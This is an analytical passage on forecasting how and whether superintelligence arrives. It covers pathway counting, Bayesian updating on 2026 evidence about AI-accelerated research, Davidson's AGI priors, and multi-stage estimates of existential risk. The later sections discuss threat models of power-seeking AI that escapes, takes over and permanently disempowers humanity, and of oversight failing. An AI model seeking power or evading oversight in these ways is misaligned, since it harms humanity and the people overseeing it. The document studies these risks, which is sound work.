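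Algorithms contributed most when hardware and spending are listed separately, but grouping those two as "scaling" would make scaling the largest contributor, with 55%. Asking which pathway contributed most makes the answers mutually exclusive, apart from ties, but it doesn't settle where one pathway stops and the next begins. The largest contributor may also supply less than half of the progress.

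The other repair is to list every combination. Each of the four pathways may or may not contribute to superintelligence, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and exactly one of them will be true. With the sorting used earlier, where scaling and collectives are gradual and the other two are sudden, they divide like this:

| Pathways that contribute | Combinations |
|---|---|
| None of the four | 1 |
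| Only gradual ones | 3 |
| Only sudden ones | 3 |
| At least one of each | 9 |

The row for "none" covers worlds without superintelligence and worlds where it came by some other route. Setting it aside leaves 15 combinations. If one sudden pathway is enough to make the whole arrival sudden, 3 of the 15 are gradual, or 20%. If one gradual pathway is enough to slow the others, 12 of the 15 are gradual, or 80%. In the original list, 50% were gradual.

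The estimate now depends almost entirely on the nine mixed combinations, and someone has to judge what would happen in each. Genewein and colleagues argue that even AI researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish. Slow growth in computing power might therefore limit recursive improvement. Giving the 16 combinations equal weight would be hard to defend, since developers are likely to look harder for a new paradigm if scaling stops working.

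Combinations also multiply quickly, with ten pathways producing 1,024. In Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), a table sorts the possibilities along five dimensions, such as how the AI gains its abilities and how it gets free. Sotala describes four combinations, but the table's main headings yield 96 and its most detailed entries yield 648, if one sliding scale is counted as either high or low.

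Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), at the think tank Centre for Future Generations, made a similar selection using morphological analysis, which lists the possible settings of each important factor and then looks for combinations that make sense together. They began with 25 candidate factors, which would give more than 33 million combinations even if each had only two settings. They published five scenarios to aid decisions rather than to predict the future, so the number of scenarios is no reason to give each one a 1 in 5 chance.

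### Why the proposed pathways are not a random sample

Even a list with no overlap contains only the pathways that somebody thought of and wrote down. Authors propose pathways that they find vivid, that they can defend in print or that resemble methods they already know. Readers therefore can't generalize from the list to all pathways, as a pollster can generalize from a thousand people chosen at random to a whole population.

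Vivid ideas get more attention than they deserve. Yampolskiy remarks that the standard plot of popular fiction, in which robots become self-aware and rebel, is probably the least likely path to dangerous AI. Sotala complains that most discussion of AI risk concerns a single scenario, in which one AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world.

Familiarity has a similar effect in technical work. Genewein and colleagues regard true paradigm shifts as nearly impossible to predict, so most of their section on them covers developments of current methods that large research communities already work on, such as better memory and continual learning. They also note that scaling is the only one of their pathways with historical data that can be used to fit a forecasting model, which presumably makes it the easiest to write papers about.

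Slattery and colleagues found that only 7% of the documents they reviewed cover the risks that arise when many AI systems interact. This figure is for risks, not pathways. Still, collectives of AI systems are one of DeepMind's four pathways and would get a 25% probability under the counting rule. How prominent a possibility seems depends a good deal on which literature a forecaster reads.

Authors also borrow from each other, as Barrett and Baum did from Bostrom's chapter for their branch on seed AI.

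It's hard to know whether these biases raise or lower an estimate of the probability of gradual arrival. Dramatic intelligence explosions make better stories, which would add sudden pathways to the list, while a preference for current methods would add gradual ones. A forecaster can at least compare lists from different years and fields, and be suspicious if the fraction of gradual pathways varies a lot between them.

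### The catch-all

Adding a catch-all category makes any list of pathways exhaustive, but the forecaster must then estimate the probability that an undescribed pathway leads to superintelligence and the probability that such a pathway would be gradual. The forecaster has very little evidence for either estimate, because a pathway no longer belongs in the catch-all once someone describes it.

The counting rule gives poor guidance on catch-all routes. Barrett and Baum's branch on seed AI ends in seven routes, three of which are catch-alls for other kinds of AGI, other novel designs and other kinds of seed AI. Giving each route an equal probability would put 3/7, or 43%, on routes nobody has described. Merging the three catch-alls into one leaves five routes and cuts that to 20%.

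Some catch-alls have other names. "Paradigm shifts" includes shifts that nobody has imagined, and Bostrom's "artificial intelligence" is broader still. Headings like these make a list look more complete than it is, because all the unknowns are in an entry that seems to describe something specific.

A forecaster who can't say whether an undescribed pathway would be gradual can still calculate how much that uncertainty affects the estimate. Suppose the catch-all has a probability of 20%, and the remaining 80% is split evenly between gradual and sudden pathways. The chance of a gradual arrival is then 40% if everything in the catch-all is sudden and 60% if everything in it is gradual. If the catch-all has a probability of 50% instead, the range is 25% to 75%.

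The best evidence for how large a catch-all should be is how much earlier lists left out. Slattery and colleagues divide AI risks into 24 types. The average classification they reviewed covers 8 of these, and the most thorough covers 20. By this measure, a typical list misses two thirds of the types of risk that other people have already identified, as well as any that nobody has thought of yet.

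That suggests a few per cent of the probability is too little for a catch-all, and people shown an incomplete list tend not to notice how much is missing. It doesn't justify giving the catch-all two thirds, because the missing types may be the less likely ones and some authors never meant to cover everything.

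## Turning the list into a probability

To turn a list of pathways into a probability, a forecaster has to judge how likely each pathway is and how likely the predicted outcome would be if superintelligence came that way. The *law of total probability*, Laplace's rule about events with several possible causes, combines these judgments.

### Where the counting rule comes from

Suppose the list answers the question "Which pathway will contribute most to superintelligence?", so that exactly one entry is true. A gradual arrival must then come with one of the four pathways as the largest contributor. These cases exclude each other, so their probabilities add up, and the probability of each case is a product. If there is a 25% chance that scaling contributes most, and a 90% chance of a gradual arrival if it does, the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.9, or 22.5%. Call the first number the pathway's weight,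 *w*, and the second its conditional probability, *c*. For *n* pathways,

P(gradual) = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ.

This holds for any partition, so people who disagree about the answer must disagree about the weights, the conditional probabilities or the list.

The counting rule follows from two simplifications. If every weight is 1/*n*, the formula gives the plain average of the conditional probabilities. If each conditional probability is also either 0 or 1, that average is *m*/*n*, where *m* is the number of pathways that fit the prediction.

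Equal weights rest on the principle of indifference. According to Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, the principle has no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory, where it is only a heuristic with a history of apparent paradoxes. Swanson builds a separate system of inductive logic to state it exactly. Forecasters can use the ordinary theory to combine weights, but not to choose the initial ones.

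Setting each conditional probability to 0 or 1, which assumes that the pathway determines the speed of arrival, also makes the answer depend more on the weights. If all four pathways had the same conditional probability, the weights would make no difference, but if some are 0 and the rest are 1, shifting the weights can move the answer anywhere from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who is unsure about the weights so has another reason not to round the conditional probabilities.

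### Relaxing the assumptions

Here is the running example with equal weights and less extreme conditional probabilities:

| Pathway | Weight | P(gradual, given that pathway) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| Collectives | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| Paradigm shifts | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.100 |
| Recursive improvement | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.600 |

The result rises from 50% to 60% because the two pathways counted as sudden gained more (0.4 and 0.3) than the two gradual ones lost (0.1 and 0.2). Whatever the weights, the result must now lie between 30% and 90%.

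The conditional probabilities are illustrative, but a forecaster could give reasons for them, including the 0.3 for recursive improvement. Genewein and colleagues explain that recursive improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the system improves. They add that growth in natural, finite systems usually slows long before it becomes extreme and traces an S-shaped curve. Nobody knows when growth would slow in AI research, so some chance of a gradual arrival seems right.

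The numbers also depend on what "gradually" means. A 0.9 for scaling is reasonable if "gradually" means that no system will be more than ten years ahead of the previous trend, but much harder to defend if it means that at least five years will separate the first AGI from the first superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would multiply it by 100,000 over five years. Scaling could therefore stay on trend and still produce superintelligence less than five years after the first AGI.

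A catch-all is one more row in the table. If it has a weight of 20% and a conditional probability of 50%, the overall probability is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50%, or 58%. The examples below leave it out to keep the arithmetic short.

### Updating the weights

Bayes' rule shows how evidence should change the weights. The forecaster multiplies each pathway's weight by the probability of seeing the evidence if that pathway is true, then divides each result by the total so that the new weights add up to 1. Only the ratios between those probabilities matter. Evidence with a 60% chance under one pathway and a 20% chance under the others has the same effect as evidence with a 6% chance and a 2% chance.

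Suppose some finding is three times as likely if recursive improvement will contribute most as it is if any other pathway will. Multiplying the four weights of 1/4 by 3, 1, 1 and 1 gives 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 6/4. Dividing by that total gives recursive improvement a weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/6. The probability of a gradual arrival is now

1/6 × (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4) + 1/2 × 0.3 = 0.35 + 0.15 = 50%.

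The prior was 60% and the posterior is 50%. Other ratios give these results:

| How many times as likely the evidence is under recursive improvement | New weight of recursive improvement | P(gradual) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10% | 66% |
| 1 | 25% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 54% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 77% | 39% |

Even strong evidence moves the answer only moderately, because recursive improvement still has a 30% chance of being gradual.

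However, evidence about which pathway AI is on may also be evidence about how fast that pathway is. Suppose we find that AI has been doing much of the work of AI research for a year, and that progress has sped up smoothly as a result. That raises the weight of recursive improvement, but it should also raise the chance that recursive improvement is gradual. If that conditional probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the answer is 0.35 + 0.25, or 60% again. Someone who updates only the weights would report a ten-point fall that the evidence doesn't support.

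### What the evidence of 2026 is worth

Several findings from the autumn of 2026 bear on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. They point in different directions.

The most striking data come from OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining and before any further training, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The evaluation organisation METR analysed the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures for 13 models tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that had been kept out of training. Lower log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, means better prediction. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This acceleration is what one would expect if AI had begun to improve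 the research that produces AI.

Some less exciting causes could also explain the bend in the graph. A LessWrong contributor, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, human researchers fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated ideas and then used computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis to beat.

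There are also doubts about the measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

Pretraining loss also misses a lot. As Anthropic's chief science officer explains in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. For example, according to Lorica (2026), *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Loss can also change without a matching change in measured capability.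 Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss that doesn't appear in two indexes of capability. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

METR has also studied Anthropic, where the case for recursive improvement is more direct. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research.

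The blogger nostalgebraist raises a good objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's roughly doubled only in late 2025. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's could be the same change happening later. Epoch AI likewise finds that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, although one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Nobody attributed the 2024 doubling to AI systems doing research, because the AI agents of the time weren't good enough.

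Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The next month, however, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because the article describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors, and they could do a great deal of that without changing the overall rate of progress.

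Epoch AI tested the harder skill of coming up with new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. In the human method, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's performance gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. The test covers a single invention, and AI could speed up research considerably by writing code and running experiments for people who have the ideas, but a fully automated research loop would need to be better at inventing methods.

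To turn these findings into a ratio, the forecaster has to estimate how likely each one would be under each pathway. The following figures are invented, and they treat the other three pathways alike:

| Finding | Chance if recursive improvement contributes most | Chance if another pathway does | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's loss falls much faster | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| DeepMind reports no significant speed-up | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
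| No model matches the human training method | 70% | 90% | 0.78 |

The ratios multiply to about 1.04, which leaves the probability of a gradual arrival at 60%. A reader who accepts gw's explanation might say that the faster fall in loss was equally likely either way, which would make the combined ratio 0.52 and the probability 64%. So the main disagreement is about how far human research can explain the bend in OpenAI's graph.

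Adding METR's study of Anthropic with a ratio of 2 would double the combined ratio to about 2.1 and lower the answer to 54%, but that probably gives the study too much weight. Multiplying ratios is valid only if the findings are independent given the pathway, and anything that sped up research at OpenAI may have sped it up at Anthropic too. All of these findings also concern AI before AGI, whereas the pathways describe what happens after it. A laboratory that saw no speed-up in October 2026 could easily see one later, which is a reason to keep every ratio fairly close to 1. A combined ratio between 1 and 2 looks defensible, and the 3 in the earlier example looks too high.

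Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking quantitatively how far AI research has been automated. They call this a relatively modest measure that could greatly improve forecasts.

### The rule of succession

Sometimes the evidence is a tally of similar cases, and Laplace had a formula for that as well. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen on every day so far. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is then

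(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the *rule of succession*, which works as if the observer had seen one extra success and one extra failure before the real trials began. After three sunrises in three mornings, it gives a probability of 4/5 that the sun will rise the next morning, instead of certainty.

The rule extends to more than two categories by adding one imaginary observation for each. If there are *K* categories, and *m* of them count as success, the probability of success next time is

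(k + m) / (n + K).

Suppose a forecaster has a record of ten technologies, eight of which arrived gradually. With two categories, "gradual" and "sudden", the chance that the next one arrives gradually is 9/12, or 75%. A second forecaster has the same record but divides "sudden" into five kinds according to the cause of the jump. There are now six categories, only one of which is gradual, and the chance is 9/16, or 56%. More data would bring the two forecasters together:

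| Record | Two categories | Six categories |
|---|---|---|
| No cases | 50% | 17% |
| 8 gradual out of 10 | 75% | 56% |
| 80 gradual out of 100 | 79% | 76% |

The first row has no cases, so *k* and *n* are both zero and the formula reduces to *m*/*K*, the share of categories that count as success. The counting rule therefore gives the same probability as the rule of succession with no observations.

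Rearranging the formula makes the effect of the categories easier to see:

(k + m) / (n + K) = [n / (n + K)] × (k/n) + [K / (n + K)] × (m/K).

The estimate is a weighted average of the observed share, *k*/*n*, and the share of categories, *m*/*K*. The list of categories counts as much as *K* real observations. A list of six categories therefore has more than half as much influence as data on ten technologies, but very little compared with data on a hundred.

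With most questions, a forecaster can wait until the data outweigh the initial choice of categories. But superintelligence will arrive for the first time only once, and by then nobody will need the forecast. Until it arrives, the initial choice keeps its full influence. The forecaster could borrow a tally from other technologies, as in the example, but would then have to justify using them as the reference class.

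### Davidson's forecast of AGI

The most thorough use of such a rule in AI forecasting is Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). Davidson asks when somebody will develop AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. He deliberately leaves out nearly everything people know about AI and uses only how long researchers have been trying, how many of them there are, how much computing power they use, and the fact that they hadn't succeeded by the end of 2020.

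He begins with Laplace's rule. If the field started in 1956 and each year is a trial, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of success the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all 16 years to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Nearly everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

Davidson doesn't trust this figure. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. The answer also changes with the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month. Nothing about AI research makes a year the right unit. This is much the same problem as with pathways, except that the forecaster is dividing up time.

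His solution is to choose the probability of success on the first trial instead of accepting 50%. He uses a generalised rule in which, after *n* failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (N + n/v).

Here 1/*N* is the first-trial probability, and *v*, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly the estimate falls. Epoch AI's explanation of the report gives an example that starts from a chance of 1/100. After 100 failures the chance drops to 1/200 if *v* is 1, but only to 1/110 if *v* is 10. Laplace's rule is the special case in which *N* is 2 and *v* is 1.

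Davidson sets the first-trial probability from reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. This also means that the length of a trial hardly affects the forecast. If the forecaster first decides that a project like this has, say, a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years, switching from yearly to monthly trials lowers the chance per trial but barely changes the forecast. Davidson favours a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 per year, with 1/300 as his central value. He considers all his arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

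With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. Davidson also tries two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total amount of research done, and a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. At the fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs that Genewein and colleagues report for the past decade, there would be about 140 computing-power trials a year. The central estimates for AGI by 2036 are 8% using research and 15% using computing power.

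He then combines the three in the way this section combined pathways. Each rule gets an initial weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to the possibility that AGI is impossible. Using those weights directly gives

0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1%.

Davidson's own, more elaborate calculation allows for a later starting date and uses Bayes' theorem to give less weight to any rule that made the failure up to 2020 look surprising. His central estimates are 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He says he set the weights by intuition.

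Sixty-four years of failure changed these numbers less than one might expect. Davidson concludes that to give AGI less than about a 5% chance by 2036, someone would have to have believed before the research began that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Starting assumptions can outweigh the evidence from 64 trials, so they matter even more for a list of pathways with no trials.

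### How the forecast has fared

Nobody can settle the forecast before the end of 2036. Even then, one outcome couldn't show that 8% was wrong, although an early arrival would be evidence for much higher estimates.

AGI by Davidson's definition had not arrived by December 2026, so the calendar-year version of his rule counts six more years as failures. Its estimate for 2036 drops from about 4% to 2.6%, mostly because fewer years are left. But those years don't look like failures to anyone who has been following AI. Genewein and colleagues write that over the last decade human-level AGI has gone from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Their examples of recent work by AI include proving the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing and translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

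Davidson lists as a weakness of his method that it excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how quickly it is approaching, which he says some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this omission made his near-term predictions too high, because the best AI systems were not nearly as capable as AGI, but by 2026 it probably made them too low.

That is a good reason not to use 8% as a forecast today, but Davidson offered it as a prior to update with other evidence. Evidence can change it a lot without being overwhelming. If the progress since 2021 was ten times as likely in a world that gets AGI by 2036 as in one that doesn't, Bayes' rule raises 8% to about 47%.

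## Combining pathways that overlap or depend on each other

The law of total probability requires cases of which exactly one is true. This works for estimating how superintelligence will arrive, but not whether it will arrive by a certain date or end in disaster. Several pathways might all lead to superintelligence by 2040, and a disaster might require several things to go wrong at once. A forecaster then has to combine the probabilities of events that can happen together, and the result depends on how strongly those events are correlated.

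### When one is enough and when all must hold

Suppose three pathways each have a 20% chance of producing superintelligence by 2040. The chance that at least one of them does so depends on how they are related:

| Relation between the pathways | Calculation | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive (no two can both succeed) | 20% + 20% + 20% | 60% |
| Independent (one succeeding says nothing about the others) | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 48.8% |
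| Always together (all succeed or all fail) | 20% | 20% |

The combined probability must lie between 20% and 60%, however the pathways are related. Real pathways to superintelligence probably fall between the last two rows, because cheaper computing power would help all of them and a chip shortage would hold all of them back.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published an "any one is enough" argument of this kind in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). The argument is that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans because it would have many possible advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, and several of them would be enough alone. But many of these advantages share one source, engineers' ability to redesign software and give it more computing power, so a list of ten of them is weaker evidence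 than ten unrelated reasons would be.

When an outcome needs several conditions to all hold, like an AND gate in a fault tree, positive dependence between them raises its probability instead of lowering it. If six conditions each have a 70% chance, the chance that all of them hold is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, if they are independent, and 70% if they always occur together.

A forecaster doesn't have to assume independence. For three conditions A, B and C,

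P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

Multiplying the probability of each condition, given that the earlier ones hold, is exact however the conditions are related. If the first of six conditions has a 70% chance, and each later one has an 85% chance once the earlier ones hold, the product is 31%, compared with 12% if 70% is used for all six. Estimating these probabilities is psychologically difficult because the forecaster has to judge each condition while imagining a world in which all the earlier ones have come true.

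### Carlsmith's six conditions

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the best-known estimate of this type. It estimates the probability that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith names six conditions and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates (2022) asked similar questions of 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Bates assumed that AGI would be invented, set no deadline, and added a condition to exclude the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe.

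| Condition, given those above it | Carlsmith | Average in Bates's survey |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiently capable AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | assumed |
| People have good reason to build and use it | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look appealing | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AI a catastrophic task | not asked | 62.5% |
| The AI meets situations that let it do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
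| The damage spreads until nearly everyone has lost power for good | 40% | 57.0% |
| This counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 5% | 18.7% |

Carlsmith later raised his estimate to about 10%, and Bates could find no published account of which of the six probabilities had changed. Small changes to five of them would double the product, for example raising the two 65% estimates to 75%, the 80% estimate to 92% and the two 40% estimates to 46%. Hardly anyone can tell a 40% chance of disempowerment from a 46% chance, so someone with a fairly stable view of AI could report either total.

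The model also considers only one AGI. Bates points out that containing the first might not mean containing the next. If so, the model would badly misdescribe the situation. If ten AGI projects each had an independent 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%. If the projects all relied on the same safety methods, so that either all failed or none did, the chance would still be 5%. So even if a catastrophe requires many conditions within each project, it can have many chances to happen across projects.

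### Many routes to ruin

MIRI's Nate Soares (2022) gives a much higher estimate in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, putting the chance that AGI leads to ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that a good outcome requires a way to deploy AGI that prevents anyone from destroying the world, a solution to the technical problem of *alignment* (giving AI systems the goals their makers intend), and an organisation competent enough internally to manage its AGI safely, and that failing at any one of these would be enough for ruin. His figure excludes the further risk of deliberate misuse.

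Carlsmith finds disaster unlikely by multiplying the probabilities of the conditions it requires. Soares lists the conditions for success instead, and finds success unlikely. If success had exactly three independent, equally likely requirements, each would need a probability below about 46% for the chance of ruin to exceed 90%. With ten such requirements, a probability of 79% each would be low enough.

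People can describe any event either as a set of conditions that must all hold or as a set of routes of which only one is needed, so the choice of description doesn't settle how likely the event is. For example, "disaster happens" can mean that every safeguard fails or that at least one route to disaster is open. The length of the list doesn't settle the probability either. Ten independent conditions that are each 99% likely will all hold about 90% of the time, while ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a less than 10% chance that at least one occurs.

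Carlsmith and Soares therefore disagree less about logic than about how hard particular things are. Carlsmith's 40% for the difficulty of making safe AI is probably the best place to look for the disagreement. Raising it to 95% and changing nothing else would give a total of 12%, still far below 90%, so Soares must also disagree about several other conditions.

### Why long chains produce low numbers

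Yudkowsky has a more specific complaint about multiplying conditions, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at best even odds at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

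One surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky's explanation of why such estimates come out too low is convincing. When people estimate the chance of passing a stage, they don't fully account for the earlier stages having been passed. If Trump had survived four stages, the theory that voters would soon tire of him would already look doubtful, and his chances at the fifth should have been well above even. People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%, and they forget that some routes to an outcome may skip stages.

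Bates's survey offers a small test, because respondents also estimated the probability of catastrophe directly. The average answer was 23.2%, compared with 18.7% from multiplying the stages. Among the 14 self-described experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. Bates takes this as a sign that the answers were fairly consistent. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would predict, though it is much smaller than his example suggests. The same people gave both sets of answers in one sitting, and some may have adjusted their estimates for the stages to match a total they already had in mind.

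The complaint applies equally to Soares's argument, since a long list of things that must go right makes success look unlikely for the same reasons. If AI developers had already found a workable strategy and solved alignment, they would probably be more competent than Soares expects, so the chance that they could manage their own organisation should be higher.

### Uncertainty about each factor

Bates was mainly interested in how much people's survey answers varied. To preserve that variation, Bates borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six conditions, multiplies the answers, and repeats this 5,000 times.

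The risk was below 3% in just over half of the simulations and at least 50% in about one in twenty. Bates's headline figure is the geometric mean of the simulations, 1.6%, which is less than a tenth of the 18.7% from the averages. A low factor reduces a product more than a high factor can restore it. For example, four factors of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth factor of 100% doesn't change the result.

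The probability of catastrophe, however, is the arithmetic mean of the simulated results, which was about 9.6%, not 1.6%. The arithmetic mean is the right average because, as with rival reference classes, only one of the simulated worlds can be the real one. When the factors are independent, uncertainty about them can't lower this mean, because the mean of the products equals the product of the means. A factor that is equally likely to be 10% or 90% affects the mean in the same way as a factor known to be 50%.

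Uncertainty does change the spread of the possible risks. The simulations suggest that many possible worlds are fairly safe and a few are terrible. Bates considers this more important than the 1.6% estimate, and recommends spending more on finding out which kind of world we live in. This advice is sound even if the estimate is wrong.

Mixing answers from different people also assumes that someone who gives a low answer to one question is no more likely to give low answers to the others. Suppose an optimist answers 20% to all six questions and a pessimist answers 95%. Multiplying each person's own answers together gives 0.006% for the optimist and 73.5% for the pessimist, an average of 37%. If their answers are mixed at random, the average product is only 3.6%, because nearly every mixture includes some of the optimist's low answers.

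Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In a later check, Bates kept each real respondent's answers together and got an arithmetic mean of about 17.3% instead of 9.6%, which removes most of the apparent fall from 18.7%. The geometric mean rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%, so the choice of average matters more here than the correlations do.

Bates also considered the objection that anyone could reach an arbitrarily low number by adding far-fetched conditions. Merging the six conditions into four made very low risks less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. This is somewhat reassuring about this model, but a forecaster who added ten more conditions could still get a very low number.

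### The survival-story method

Most estimates of this sort begin with a story about how disaster could happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, begin with how humanity could avoid one. They consider an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. A *survival story* is a way for one of the premises to turn out false. There are four:

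- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any such AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't include a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people considerable freedom in their own lives.

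Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for each story. A technical plateau seems doubtful given recent progress and the talent and money going into AI. A ban would need worldwide agreement, even though every country and company has a reason to break it. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and conflict over human attempts to control AI. Oversight depends on fallible parts, such as human supervisors and shutdown switches.

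Their time frame is a few thousand years, which makes the last problem much worse. An oversight system with a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year would have a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years.

To estimate the probability of doom, they multiply four probabilities of failure:

P(doom) = P(technical plateau fails)
× P(cultural plateau fails, given that technical plateau fails)
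× P(alignment fails, given that both plateaus fail)
× P(oversight fails, given that the other three fail).

They compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, stopping at the first head. Humanity survives if any coin lands heads and is destroyed if all four land tails. Each probability assumes that the earlier stories have failed, so that worlds where stories overlap aren't counted twice. For example, scientific barriers might make powerful AI impossible in a world that would have banned it anyway, and that world's survival should be counted only once. The probability of a ban should therefore be estimated on the assumption that powerful AI is scientifically possible.

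Cappelen and colleagues then work out the result for five imaginary people. The middle columns show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
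| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

They conclude that moderate disagreements about the stories produce very large disagreements about doom, and that anyone who isn't a strong optimist will find it hard to get the probability of doom below about 5%. For example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance of saving humanity must still give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working in the remaining cases to get the probability down to 5%. They think the difficulties they raised rule out the strong optimist's numbers.

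Two of their figures need correcting. For a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance, they report a chance of doom from roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or 32% (five layers would give 24%). They also say that the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but that is how many times larger the pessimist's chance of doom is. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34%, a difference of about a factor of three.

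### What the four stories leave out

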